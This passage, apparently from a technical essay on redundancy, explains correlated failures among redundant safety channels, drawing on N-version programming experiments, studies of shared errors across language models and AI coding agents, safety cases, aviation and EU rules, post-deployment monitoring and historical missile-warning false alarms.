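Here p is the average failure probability. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability p². This holds only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Any difference in difficulty makes joint failure more likely than p². The same argument applies to learned components if θ(x) is the share of the models a team might have trained that would fail on x.

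Suppose two channels each miss 1% of dangerous cases overall, but 1% of the cases defeat each channel half the time, for example because fog hides the danger. These harder cases contribute 0.5 percentage points to each channel's miss rate, so each channel must miss about 0.5% of the remaining cases. If the misses are otherwise independent, both channels miss about 0.01 × 0.5² of all dangers, or 0.25%. This is 25 times the 0.01% expected if the channels failed fully independently.

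| The system sounds if | Misses if channels are independent | Misses if 1% of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel does | 1% | 1% |
| either of two does | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| any of three does | 0.0001% | 0.125% |
| at least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| both of two do | 1.99% | 1.75% |

The prediction gets worse as channels are added, and with three it is wrong by a factor of 1,250. Majority voting only halves the misses, and adding more voters would not help with the hard cases, where a majority is as likely to be wrong as right. If each channel missed 60% of those cases, a majority of three would miss 65% and a majority of five 68%. Unlike the other arrangements, requiring both channels to raise the alarm works slightly better when misses coincide, because fewer different dangers are missed, but it gives more false alarms when those coincide.

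### Making different cases hard for different channels

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to channels that teams deliberately design in different ways. Each design method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two channels can therefore miss the same danger less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera misses half the dangers in one 1% of cases because of low sun, and a radar misses half in a different 1% because of clutter. If each misses 1% on average across all cases, both miss the same danger in about 0.008% of cases, slightly below the 0.01% expected under independence.

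A different sensor is therefore a better second channel than another network that reads the same image. Different programming languages or suppliers help only if they change which cases are hard for each channel.

Channels also share power supplies, clocks, maintenance crews and software updates. Failure of several channels for one such reason is a common-cause failure. Hardware engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel, and that the rest are independent:

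P(all n channels fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]^n

With p at 1% and β at 10%, two channels fail together in 0.108% of cases and three in 0.100%, so the third adds almost no protection. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives sensors a β of 1% to 10%, depending on how well the designer has separated them.

Those values come from experience with hardware, so they are weak evidence about trained models. A β measured on two channels is also unreliable for predicting failures in a system with three. In the example with hard cases, two channels fail together as often as if β were about 25%. Using that β for three channels would predict that all three fail in 0.25% of cases, twice the true figure, and that a majority fails in 0.26%, about half the true figure.

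### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

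The researchers gave 27 students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote their programs in Pascal. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

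Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and at least four failed on 361 of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all of those inputs. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would be expected to share 0.3 failures. Some mistakes were conceptual. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

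Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an 18-fold improvement. The published failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

The reply answers criticisms from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were short, that the students who wrote them had followed no prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiments, which used stricter methods, had found hardly any identical faults.

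Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than the programs in the critics' experiments, where data existed to compare them. They had used the 200 tests only to screen programs that the students had already tested. The critics' longer specification fixed much of the design, which left less room for programs to differ.

Their best answer is that the critics had counted identical faults, and a low count doesn't show independence because two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input. The critics had published no statistical test of joint failures. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

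One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs produce the same wrong output. This argument has some merit for programs with many possible outputs, although giving no result can also be a failure. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no alarm, because two channels that miss a danger always give the same wrong output.

Knight and Leveson showed that a designer cannot calculate the reliability of a redundant system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Their experiment covered one small problem, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

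### The same test with AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents from different companies in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, which many agents made, was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

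Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would be about 173. Voting was much more effective against that program's failures than against those caused by the shared mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when the same model wrote all five. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.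 Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A designer may also use several models directly as channels, for example by asking three language models whether a report describes a real danger. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

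Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models: the more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. CAPA uses the probabilities each model gives to each answer. For plain yes-or-no outputs, it compares only which cases each model gets right.

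The two channels in the fog example have a similarity of only 0.24, but they fail together 25 times as often as independent channels would. When errors are rare, even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of a second channel. Kim and colleagues' measure does not show this for a yes-or-no alarm, because two wrong channels always agree.

Measuring how often pairs of channels fail together is also not enough for systems with three or more channels. Suppose each of three channels misses 1% of dangers, and both channels in any pair miss the same 0.25% of dangers. A majority vote could then miss anywhere from 0.25% of dangers, if all three channels share the same misses, to 0.75%, if no danger is missed by all three.

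In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models studied, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of the problems.

Voting can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. This can happen even when channels fail independently, if their error rates differ. If one channel misses 1% of dangers and two others miss 10% each, a majority vote misses 1.2%.

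Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could exploit patterns they shared. They also counted the models' shared wrong answers on other tasks, adjusting for questions with especially tempting wrong options. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

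Most of these tests used examination questions, on which models err far more often than a safety component is allowed to, so they do not measure how often two smoke detectors or two sepsis models would both miss the same event. But they show that getting each channel from a different company is weak evidence that the channels fail separately.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a case in which multiplying two numbers is valid, and Burns and Littlewood summarise the argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that engineers may have made it perfect, meaning it will never fail. The system is safe if either channel responds.

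1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, which is the same for every demand.
3. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.
4. An imperfect B might fail on exactly the demands that defeat A. The argument assumes this worst case, so the result is an upper limit:

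P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000. If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, we can't claim that both will fail together on only 1 in a million, because nobody knows how much their failures overlap.

The weakness is that the assessor doesn't know the two numbers exactly. If the same team built both channels and was less careful than it seemed, both estimates are too low. Suppose the assessor thinks the team is equally likely to be good, with values of 0.0002 and 0.2%, or poor, with values of 0.0018 and 1.8%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, but the expected product is 1.64 in 100,000, not 1 in 100,000. A gap in a shared specification could do more damage, because A would fail on the omitted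 danger and B would certainly be imperfect.

Burns and Littlewood apply the argument to missed deadlines in control computers, where channel A runs the full software and channel B runs only the critical part. They argue that doubts about the two channels are independent because engineers check A by measurement and B by mathematical analysis.

For a learned warning component, B could be a written rule like the one in the fire alarm, which sounds the alarm above 70°C. The rule may be perfect for fires that heat the sensor, but not for a smouldering fire that produces only smoke. The limit therefore applies only to dangers that the rule covers. It also applies only to misses, because A can still cause false alarms. If B fails once, its probability of being imperfect becomes 1, and engineers can claim no more than A's own reliability for the system until they have found and repaired the fault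 and made a new case for B.

### When redundancy makes a system less safe

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, argues that redundancy can itself cause accidents. He describes several ways this can happen in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites.

Extra parts make a system more complex and can fail in harmful ways. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety device came loose and blocked the coolant, causing a partial meltdown. In a warning system, the part that counts the votes is an obvious risk. If two independent channels under the "either" rule miss 1 true alarm in 10,000, a vote counter that loses another 1 in 10,000 doubles the miss rate.

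People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. If two inspectors each miss 1% of dangers when working alone but more than 10% when working as a pair, the pair does worse than one inspector working alone, even if their misses are independent. Software teams may be similarly tempted to check each version less carefully. In their reply, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis's suggestion that combining unverified, untested versions might cut costs while increasing reliability.

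Finally, organisations may take more risks with a system because it has a backup. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, some managers relied on a second rubber seal in each booster joint, but the cold stiffened both. If a second channel makes failures a tenth as likely but operators respond by taking 20 times as many risks, accidents double.

Scholars of high-reliability organisations, such as Todd La Porte, view redundancy more favourably. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where overlapping checks seem to be one reason accidents are rare. Burns and Littlewood likewise point to aircraft controls and railway signals that use diverse software and have been very reliable over long service. Sagan's cases show that redundancy can cause accidents, but they don't show how many it has prevented.

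I find Sagan's argument about care more convincing for people than for machines. A radar works the same after an engineer installs a camera beside it, but the engineers who maintain the radar might become less careful. A designer can guard against this by keeping each channel's own limit on misses and false alarms, and by not letting operators claim a safety benefit from the second channel until tests have measured its effect.

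### When a person counts as a channel

Safety arguments often treat the human operator as a second channel. Suppose a component misses 1% of dangers and a person working alone misses 10%. If their misses were independent, 0.1% of dangers would get past both. But the person usually looks at the same data and also sees the component's advice, both of which make them more likely to miss the same dangers as the component.

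A trial can separate the effect of hard cases from that of automation bias. In an example with invented figures, people who cannot see the component's output miss 40% of the dangers that it misses, because those cases are hard for everyone. The joint miss rate is then 0.4%. When people can see that the component has given no warning, they miss 70%, which raises the joint rate to 0.7%. Automation bias accounts for the increase. The safety case should use 70% instead of 10% for the failure rate of the human backup.

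A person who reviews only alarms does not protect against misses. The analysts who check wildfire alerts can reject a false alarm caused by a snow blower, but they won't find a fire that the software overlooked unless they also watch the cameras that have not raised an alert. Reviewing only alerts therefore applies the voting rule that requires both channels to agree.

People come closest to being a separate channel when they have information that the component lacks. A nurse can notice that a patient is confused before anyone enters it in the record. A pilot looking out of the window at a No Entry sign is less separate from a camera, because the same fog affects both. The person also needs time to judge the case before seeing the advice, and the authority to act on that judgement.

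People may make more varied errors than language models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical values among human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that a human check could add more than another model, but the human figures compare people with each other, so they don't show how closely a person's errors match a model's.

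### A test plan for joint failures

The plan below measures misses. Testers then repeat it with safe cases to measure false alarms.

1. **List what the channels share.** This includes sensors, power, clocks, maps, training data, base models, specifications, suppliers and maintenance staff. Testers deliberately disturb each shared item they can, for example by cutting the power or sending a wrong time, and record which channels fail.
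2. **Run every channel on the same cases.** Separate tests of each channel cannot reveal joint failures. Testers fix the software versions and record each channel's output as well as the final vote. If a person is one of the channels, some cases show the component's advice and others do not.
3. **Start with a small test.** With 1% misses per channel, independence predicts 0.2 joint misses in 2,000 dangerous cases. Two or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If the channels fail together 25 times as often as independence predicts, this test has a 96% chance of revealing it.
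4. **Compare the count with independence.** Nogueira and colleagues calculate the expected number of joint failures as F_A × F_B / T, where F_A and F_B are the failures of each channel and T is the number of tests. If two channels each miss 1,000 of 100,000 dangers, independence predicts 10 joint misses. The channels in the fog example would have about 250.
5. **Check the reference answers.** If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, two perfect channels will appear to fail together in 0.1% of cases, ten times the independent prediction for channels with 1% misses. Reviewers who have not seen the outputs should recheck every joint failure. They should also recheck a sample of the cases that all channels apparently got right, because a label may contain the same mistake as the channels.
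6. **Break the results down by conditions.** Fog, night and extreme inputs need enough cases of their own, since that is where channels are most likely to fail together.
7. **Test the claim itself.** As for a single component, a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 under the "either" rule takes about 30,000 dangerous cases, here without a joint miss. Independent channels with 1% misses are exactly at that limit and would almost always fail the test, so each channel has to be better than 1%. Redundancy does not make extreme claims testable either. As Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a claim of one in a billion for the system requires evidence that joint failures are equally rare.
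8. **Find the cause of each joint failure, and repeat the test after changes.** Nogueira and colleagues found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault. An update can also remove a difference between channels, for example if two suppliers switch to the same base model.

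## Approving the component and monitoring it in service

Someone has to decide whether the test results for the component, its users, its fallback and its redundant channels together justify putting the component into service. In many industries, the applicant presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator still needs this argument after approval, because any of its assumptions may stop being true.

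### How a safety case fits together

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual layout as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the cockpit alert that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs, a short version might look like this (the test results are invented):

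| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At listed airports, by day and at up to 30 knots, the alert misses at most 2 in 10,000 signs |
| Operating conditions | Standard signs and no fog; otherwise the alert is off and the display shows this |
| Evidence | 15,000 recorded encounters with signs and no miss; a simulator trial with pilots; tests with the camera unplugged |
| Argument | The recordings are a fair sample of future encounters, so they support the claim with 95% confidence |
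| Assumptions | Pilots keep looking for signs; a flight passes two of them |
| Remaining doubts | Snow on signs; airports that change their lighting |

The claim can be false even when the evidence is accurate, because the recordings may not be a fair sample. Suppose the team filmed 15,400 encounters and discarded 400 because the labellers could not agree whether the sign was legible. Many of those signs were faded or had the sun behind them, but the claim still covers such signs. If the system misses four of the 400 and none of the other 15,000, its miss rate is 2.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

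To find such a link, a reviewer asks how the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. The reviewer then compares what the claim covers with what the tests covered, including the places, dates, software version, definition of a failure and number of cases at each step. Here the number of cases drops from 15,400 to 15,000, and the applicant has to explain why. The same check on the Michigan sepsis figures would reveal the patients who became septic before the model had a usable score.

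Lee and colleagues explain why AI makes these arguments harder to make. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Applicants often claim that a system is "no worse" than current practice, although nobody has certified current practice. An outside supplier may also change the underlying model without notice. They propose reusable templates, along with software that updates the safety case after each round of tests. The software would keep the figures up to date, but a person would still have to judge whether the new results support the original argument.

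### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with John Knight, criticised safety cases in 2011 for inviting confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear results in its favour. She argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board, supports her argument. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had left about 40% of the hazards "open".

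Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case also records reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters. One defeater for the sign alert would be that the 400 discarded recordings contain signs the system would miss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with its severity, the reason for raising or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. If an assumption later proves false, reviewers can reopen a dismissed doubt. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of numerical confidence scores that people can manipulate to look rigorous.

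The reply is partly convincing, because a failed attempt to show that a system is unsafe is good evidence for a safety case. But the form of a safety case can't make anyone want to find problems. The people who write the defeaters should therefore not gain from approval. An organisation can also test them as it tests operators, by planting a known flaw in a copy of the safety case and checking whether they find it.

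### What the rules require in December 2026

EASA's 2024 guidance for European aviation, which is still advisory, initially accepts learned components on aircraft only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to "major" failures. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for part of a conventional system, for instance if it has a backup, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component.

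EASA proposed its first AI rules on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and they were still not final in September 2026. According to AVweb, a second proposal will apply them to each area of aviation.

The joint industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, again up to level C on aircraft. Its limit for air traffic systems is one level higher than EASA's. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. The draft leaves out human factors, a serious gap for decision support, and a separate report on them is also unfinished.

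In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring AI. The FAA wants to apply existing safety rules where they are adequate and start with lower-risk uses while designers and the agency agree on new methods. A government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI components.

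For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, calls for safety requirements for the AI, controls on its data, an assurance argument and monitoring in use. The developer sets the error limits. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, gives advice but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are enough, extra measures can fill the gaps, or no known measures are sufficient. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.

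US medical-device rules address updates most directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the method and pass marks for testing each one, and the risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for safety components do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products such as medical devices. It defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the duties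 by calling an alert a convenience if its failure would endanger people.

Under the Act, providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after sale. They must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. For aircraft and machinery, these requirements apply through sector rules. For example, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

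Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives the owner of an old model a reason not to improve it.

| Document | Status | Numbers | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance | Advisory; binding rules proposed | Failure probability, if the safety assessment needs one | Controlled training, explanation, monitoring |
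| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Performance thresholds | More objectives for more severe failures |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not a rule | None specific to AI; existing aircraft limits apply | Method agreed with the FAA |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Set by the developer | Assurance argument, data controls, monitoring |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advisory | None | Choice of extra measures by class of technology |
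| US change plans for medical devices | Available, optional | Pass marks proposed by the manufacturer | Agreed method for each change |
| EU AI Act | Main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Thresholds set by the provider | Logs, oversight, monitoring, incident reports |

None of these documents gives an acceptable miss rate for learned warning components in general. An applicant can follow every process they describe and still propose a limit that is too loose, so the approver has to check how the applicant derived that limit from the hazard.

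### Silent trials and staged release

Before release, operators can run a warning component in a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the system records its outputs but doesn't show them to staff. This may be the last chance to measure the component without influencing events. Once staff see the alarms, they act on them, and a successful response can prevent the event that would have shown the alarm was correct.

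Suppose a component raises 200 alarms, of which 100 are true, and prompt action prevents the danger in 50 of the true cases before anyone can confirm it. The records then show only 50 true alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 50% to 25%. If developers retrain the model on these records, the model will learn to treat the 50 prevented cases as safe.

A silent trial has to run long enough to include enough dangerous cases. Measuring a hit rate of around 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 of them. At Michigan's sepsis rate, the trial would need to cover about 9,000 hospital stays, but for a danger present in 1 case in 10,000 it would need 3.7 million cases. When the danger is rare, a silent trial is therefore mainly useful for measuring false alarms and finding technical faults.

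Hiding the software's outputs from staff also raises an ethical problem, because the software may detect a danger that they have overlooked. One solution is to have an independent reviewer watch the outputs and pass on urgent cases, with a record of each intervention.

After the silent trial, the operator can show the alerts on one ward or in a few aircraft while keeping the old alarm running. The operator extends the release only if the results stay within limits set beforehand. The operator also needs to measure people's responses again at this stage, because a silent trial does not measure them.

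### Finding the misses that nobody recorded

Many systems save a detailed record only when an alarm sounds, so they keep no such record of a miss. If a pilot notices the hazard anyway, no accident follows and nobody files a report. If a patient dies after a missed warning, the death may look like the natural course of the illness. An operator who counts only reported misses may therefore think the component is much more reliable than it is.

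The component should therefore also log judgements that produce no alert, including the input, score, threshold, software version and what the person did. EASA asks for data on near misses as well as accidents, with enough detail to trace their causes. For the sign alert, a near miss might be hard braking within 20 metres of a sign that triggered no alert.

Operators can then compare the log with records that don't depend on the component, such as laboratory results, insurance claims or calls from the public. They can also have experts review a sample of cases in which the component gave no warning. At Michigan's rates, about 2% of hospital stays without a warning involve sepsis, so reviewing 1,000 of them at random would find about 20 misses. If sepsis occurred in 1 stay in 10,000 and the model missed 40% of cases, only about 1 in 20,000 stays without a warning would be a miss.

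Reviewing only cases that scored just below the threshold can leave many misses undetected. Suppose a log contains 1,000 such cases and 99,000 with lower scores, and experts review 500 from each group. They find ten misses in the first group, so they estimate about 20 in that group, and they find none in the second. With none found in 500, the 95% upper confidence limit on the second group's miss rate is still about 0.6%, or almost 600 misses. Confident errors are in this second group, so the operator also needs outside records and planted test cases.

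### Drift checks and stopping rules

Inputs, alarm rates and outcomes can all reveal a distribution shift. Changes in inputs appear soonest but often do no harm. Outcomes are the best evidence but may take months to arrive. Alarm rates are quick to check but easy to misread. For example, the Michigan model raises about 1,876 alarms per 10,000 stays. If it missed 100 more cases and raised 100 more false alarms over those stays, the total would stay the same while the hit rate fell from 60% to 36%.

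EASA suggests repeating the original safety assessment with data from service. This is better than monitoring a single accuracy figure because it also tests the assessment's assumptions, such as two signs per flight.

The operator should decide before release which results will stop the component, because afterwards people who depend on it will find reasons why each failure was a special case. Suppose the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 demands, the system faces 20,000 demands a year, and the rule is to suspend the component at its sixth miss in a year. A component exactly at the limit will average two misses a year and has a 1.7% chance of being suspended within the year. A component that misses four times as often has an 81% chance.

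Six misses are far too many if each could kill someone. In that case, the rule has to count the misses that people or other barriers caught, and require the component to be stopped after the first one they did not catch. A component that meets the limit has only a 5% chance of at least one miss in a year of 500 demands, so even one miss, caught or not, justifies an immediate investigation.

Some events should stop the component even if they happen only once, because they disprove part of the safety case. One example is an alert that fails without the display showing that it is off. Anyone on duty should be able to suspend the component, but only an independent assessor should be able to restart it. Suspension is safe only if the fallback works and people can still do the task unaided, so they need regular practice without the component.

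### What still counts after retraining

Suppose developers retrain the sign detector because it misses faded signs. The new version may have the same name, sensors and program code, but it fails on a different set of inputs.

| Earlier evidence | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and error limits | Yes, if the use is unchanged |
| Data on operating conditions | Yes, if they are still current |
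| Test recordings | Only if developers kept them out of training and did not tune the model to them |
| Alarm threshold and calibration | No; the same score may now mean a different risk |
| Failure-free operation | Only as far as the assessor can show that the new version is no worse |
| Trials with users | Partly; repeat them if the number or type of errors has changed |
| Tests of the monitor and of joint failures | No; both depend on which errors the model makes |

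Testers should run both versions on the same new cases. In an invented example with 60,000 encounters, the old version misses 12 signs and the new one misses six. If the testers had planned to allow up to six misses, the new version's result is just good enough to support the limit of 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

The new version fixed nine of the old misses but added three new ones, which the totals do not show. If the two versions were equally good, a split of 9 to 3 or better in favour of the new one would still occur about 7% of the time. Suppose also that all three new misses come from one airport with unusual lighting, which supplied 1,000 of the encounters. The miss rate there is 3 in 1,000, or 15 times the limit. The developers should fix the problem or exclude that airport before release.

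The developer should not make the final decision alone. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that its proposal does not permit learning during certified operations. Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. It makes sense to let the developer release changes that an approved plan covers, once an independent assessor confirms that they passed the agreed tests. Changes that introduce a new sensor, a new user group or wider operating conditions should go back to the approver.

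The operator needs the right to refuse an update and return to the previous version. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract has to lock the version, or the operator may be using a component that nobody has approved.

### When to refuse approval

Refusal can also cost lives, because a component that misses 40% of septic patients may still help if staff would otherwise find fewer of them. Before refusing, the approver should consider a narrower use, such as daylight only or a role in which the component can add alarms but never cancel them. An applicant who lacks evidence can also extend the silent trial. Outright refusal is justified if any of these problems remains:

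- **The limit has no basis in the hazard.** The applicant reports high accuracy but cannot explain how many misses or false alarms the use can tolerate.
- **Nobody can obtain the evidence.** The claim needs more dangerous events than anyone can record or realistically simulate, and no other barrier makes a looser limit acceptable.
- **A single error can cause irreversible harm.** Nothing stands between the component's output and the harm, or the only barrier is a person without the time or information to disagree.
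- **Misses would stay invisible.** The operator has no independent record of dangerous events and no plan to look for them.
- **The applicant withholds results.** Reviewers cannot see discarded cases, failed tests or earlier versions' errors.
- **Nobody can switch it off.** The organisation has removed the old system or lost the skills to work without the new one, so a stopping rule would exist only on paper.

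## The procedure applied to missile early warning

In missile early warning, a false alarm could lead a government to start a nuclear war, and a miss could let an attack destroy the forces and leaders meant to respond. People have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. No country has faced a nuclear missile attack, so the best evidence about these systems comes from their false alarms.

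### From satellite to president

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe the American chain as it stood in 1980, when the two senators investigated it for the Armed Services Committee:

1. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and computers compare it with the glow of known missiles.
2. Minutes later, ground radars pick up the missile itself and track its path.
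3. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, assesses whether the data show an attack on North America.
4. Duty officers at four command posts confer about anything ambiguous. If a threat seems possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president.

Satellites and radars detect missiles, and NORAD assesses what they detect. Advising on how to respond is a separate task. All these steps have to fit within a missile's flight time, which Sankaran (2019) puts at 8 to 35 minutes in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*.

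The American rule, which engineers call dual phenomenology, is that two different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar track. This is the best type of redundancy because the cases that are hard for one sensor are usually easy for the other.

The order in which sensors respond also helps show whether a warning is real. In June 1978, a computer error at one radar site set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) notes in *Daily Report Item*, a White House memo, that an attack looked very unlikely from the start because that radar is one of the last in the warning sequence.

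Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also react to many harmless events. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed, one caused by an old rocket body falling from orbit, one by a Soviet training launch, and two by computer faults. According to the senators' 1980 account, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

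### What failed in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces this to test data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents, staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output reached the live display for reasons that NORAD could not reproduce. It calls the popular story that a technician loaded the wrong tape a distortion.

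Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that within minutes officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no sign of an attack.

The 1980 alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to test its lines to the other command posts. The messages had the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

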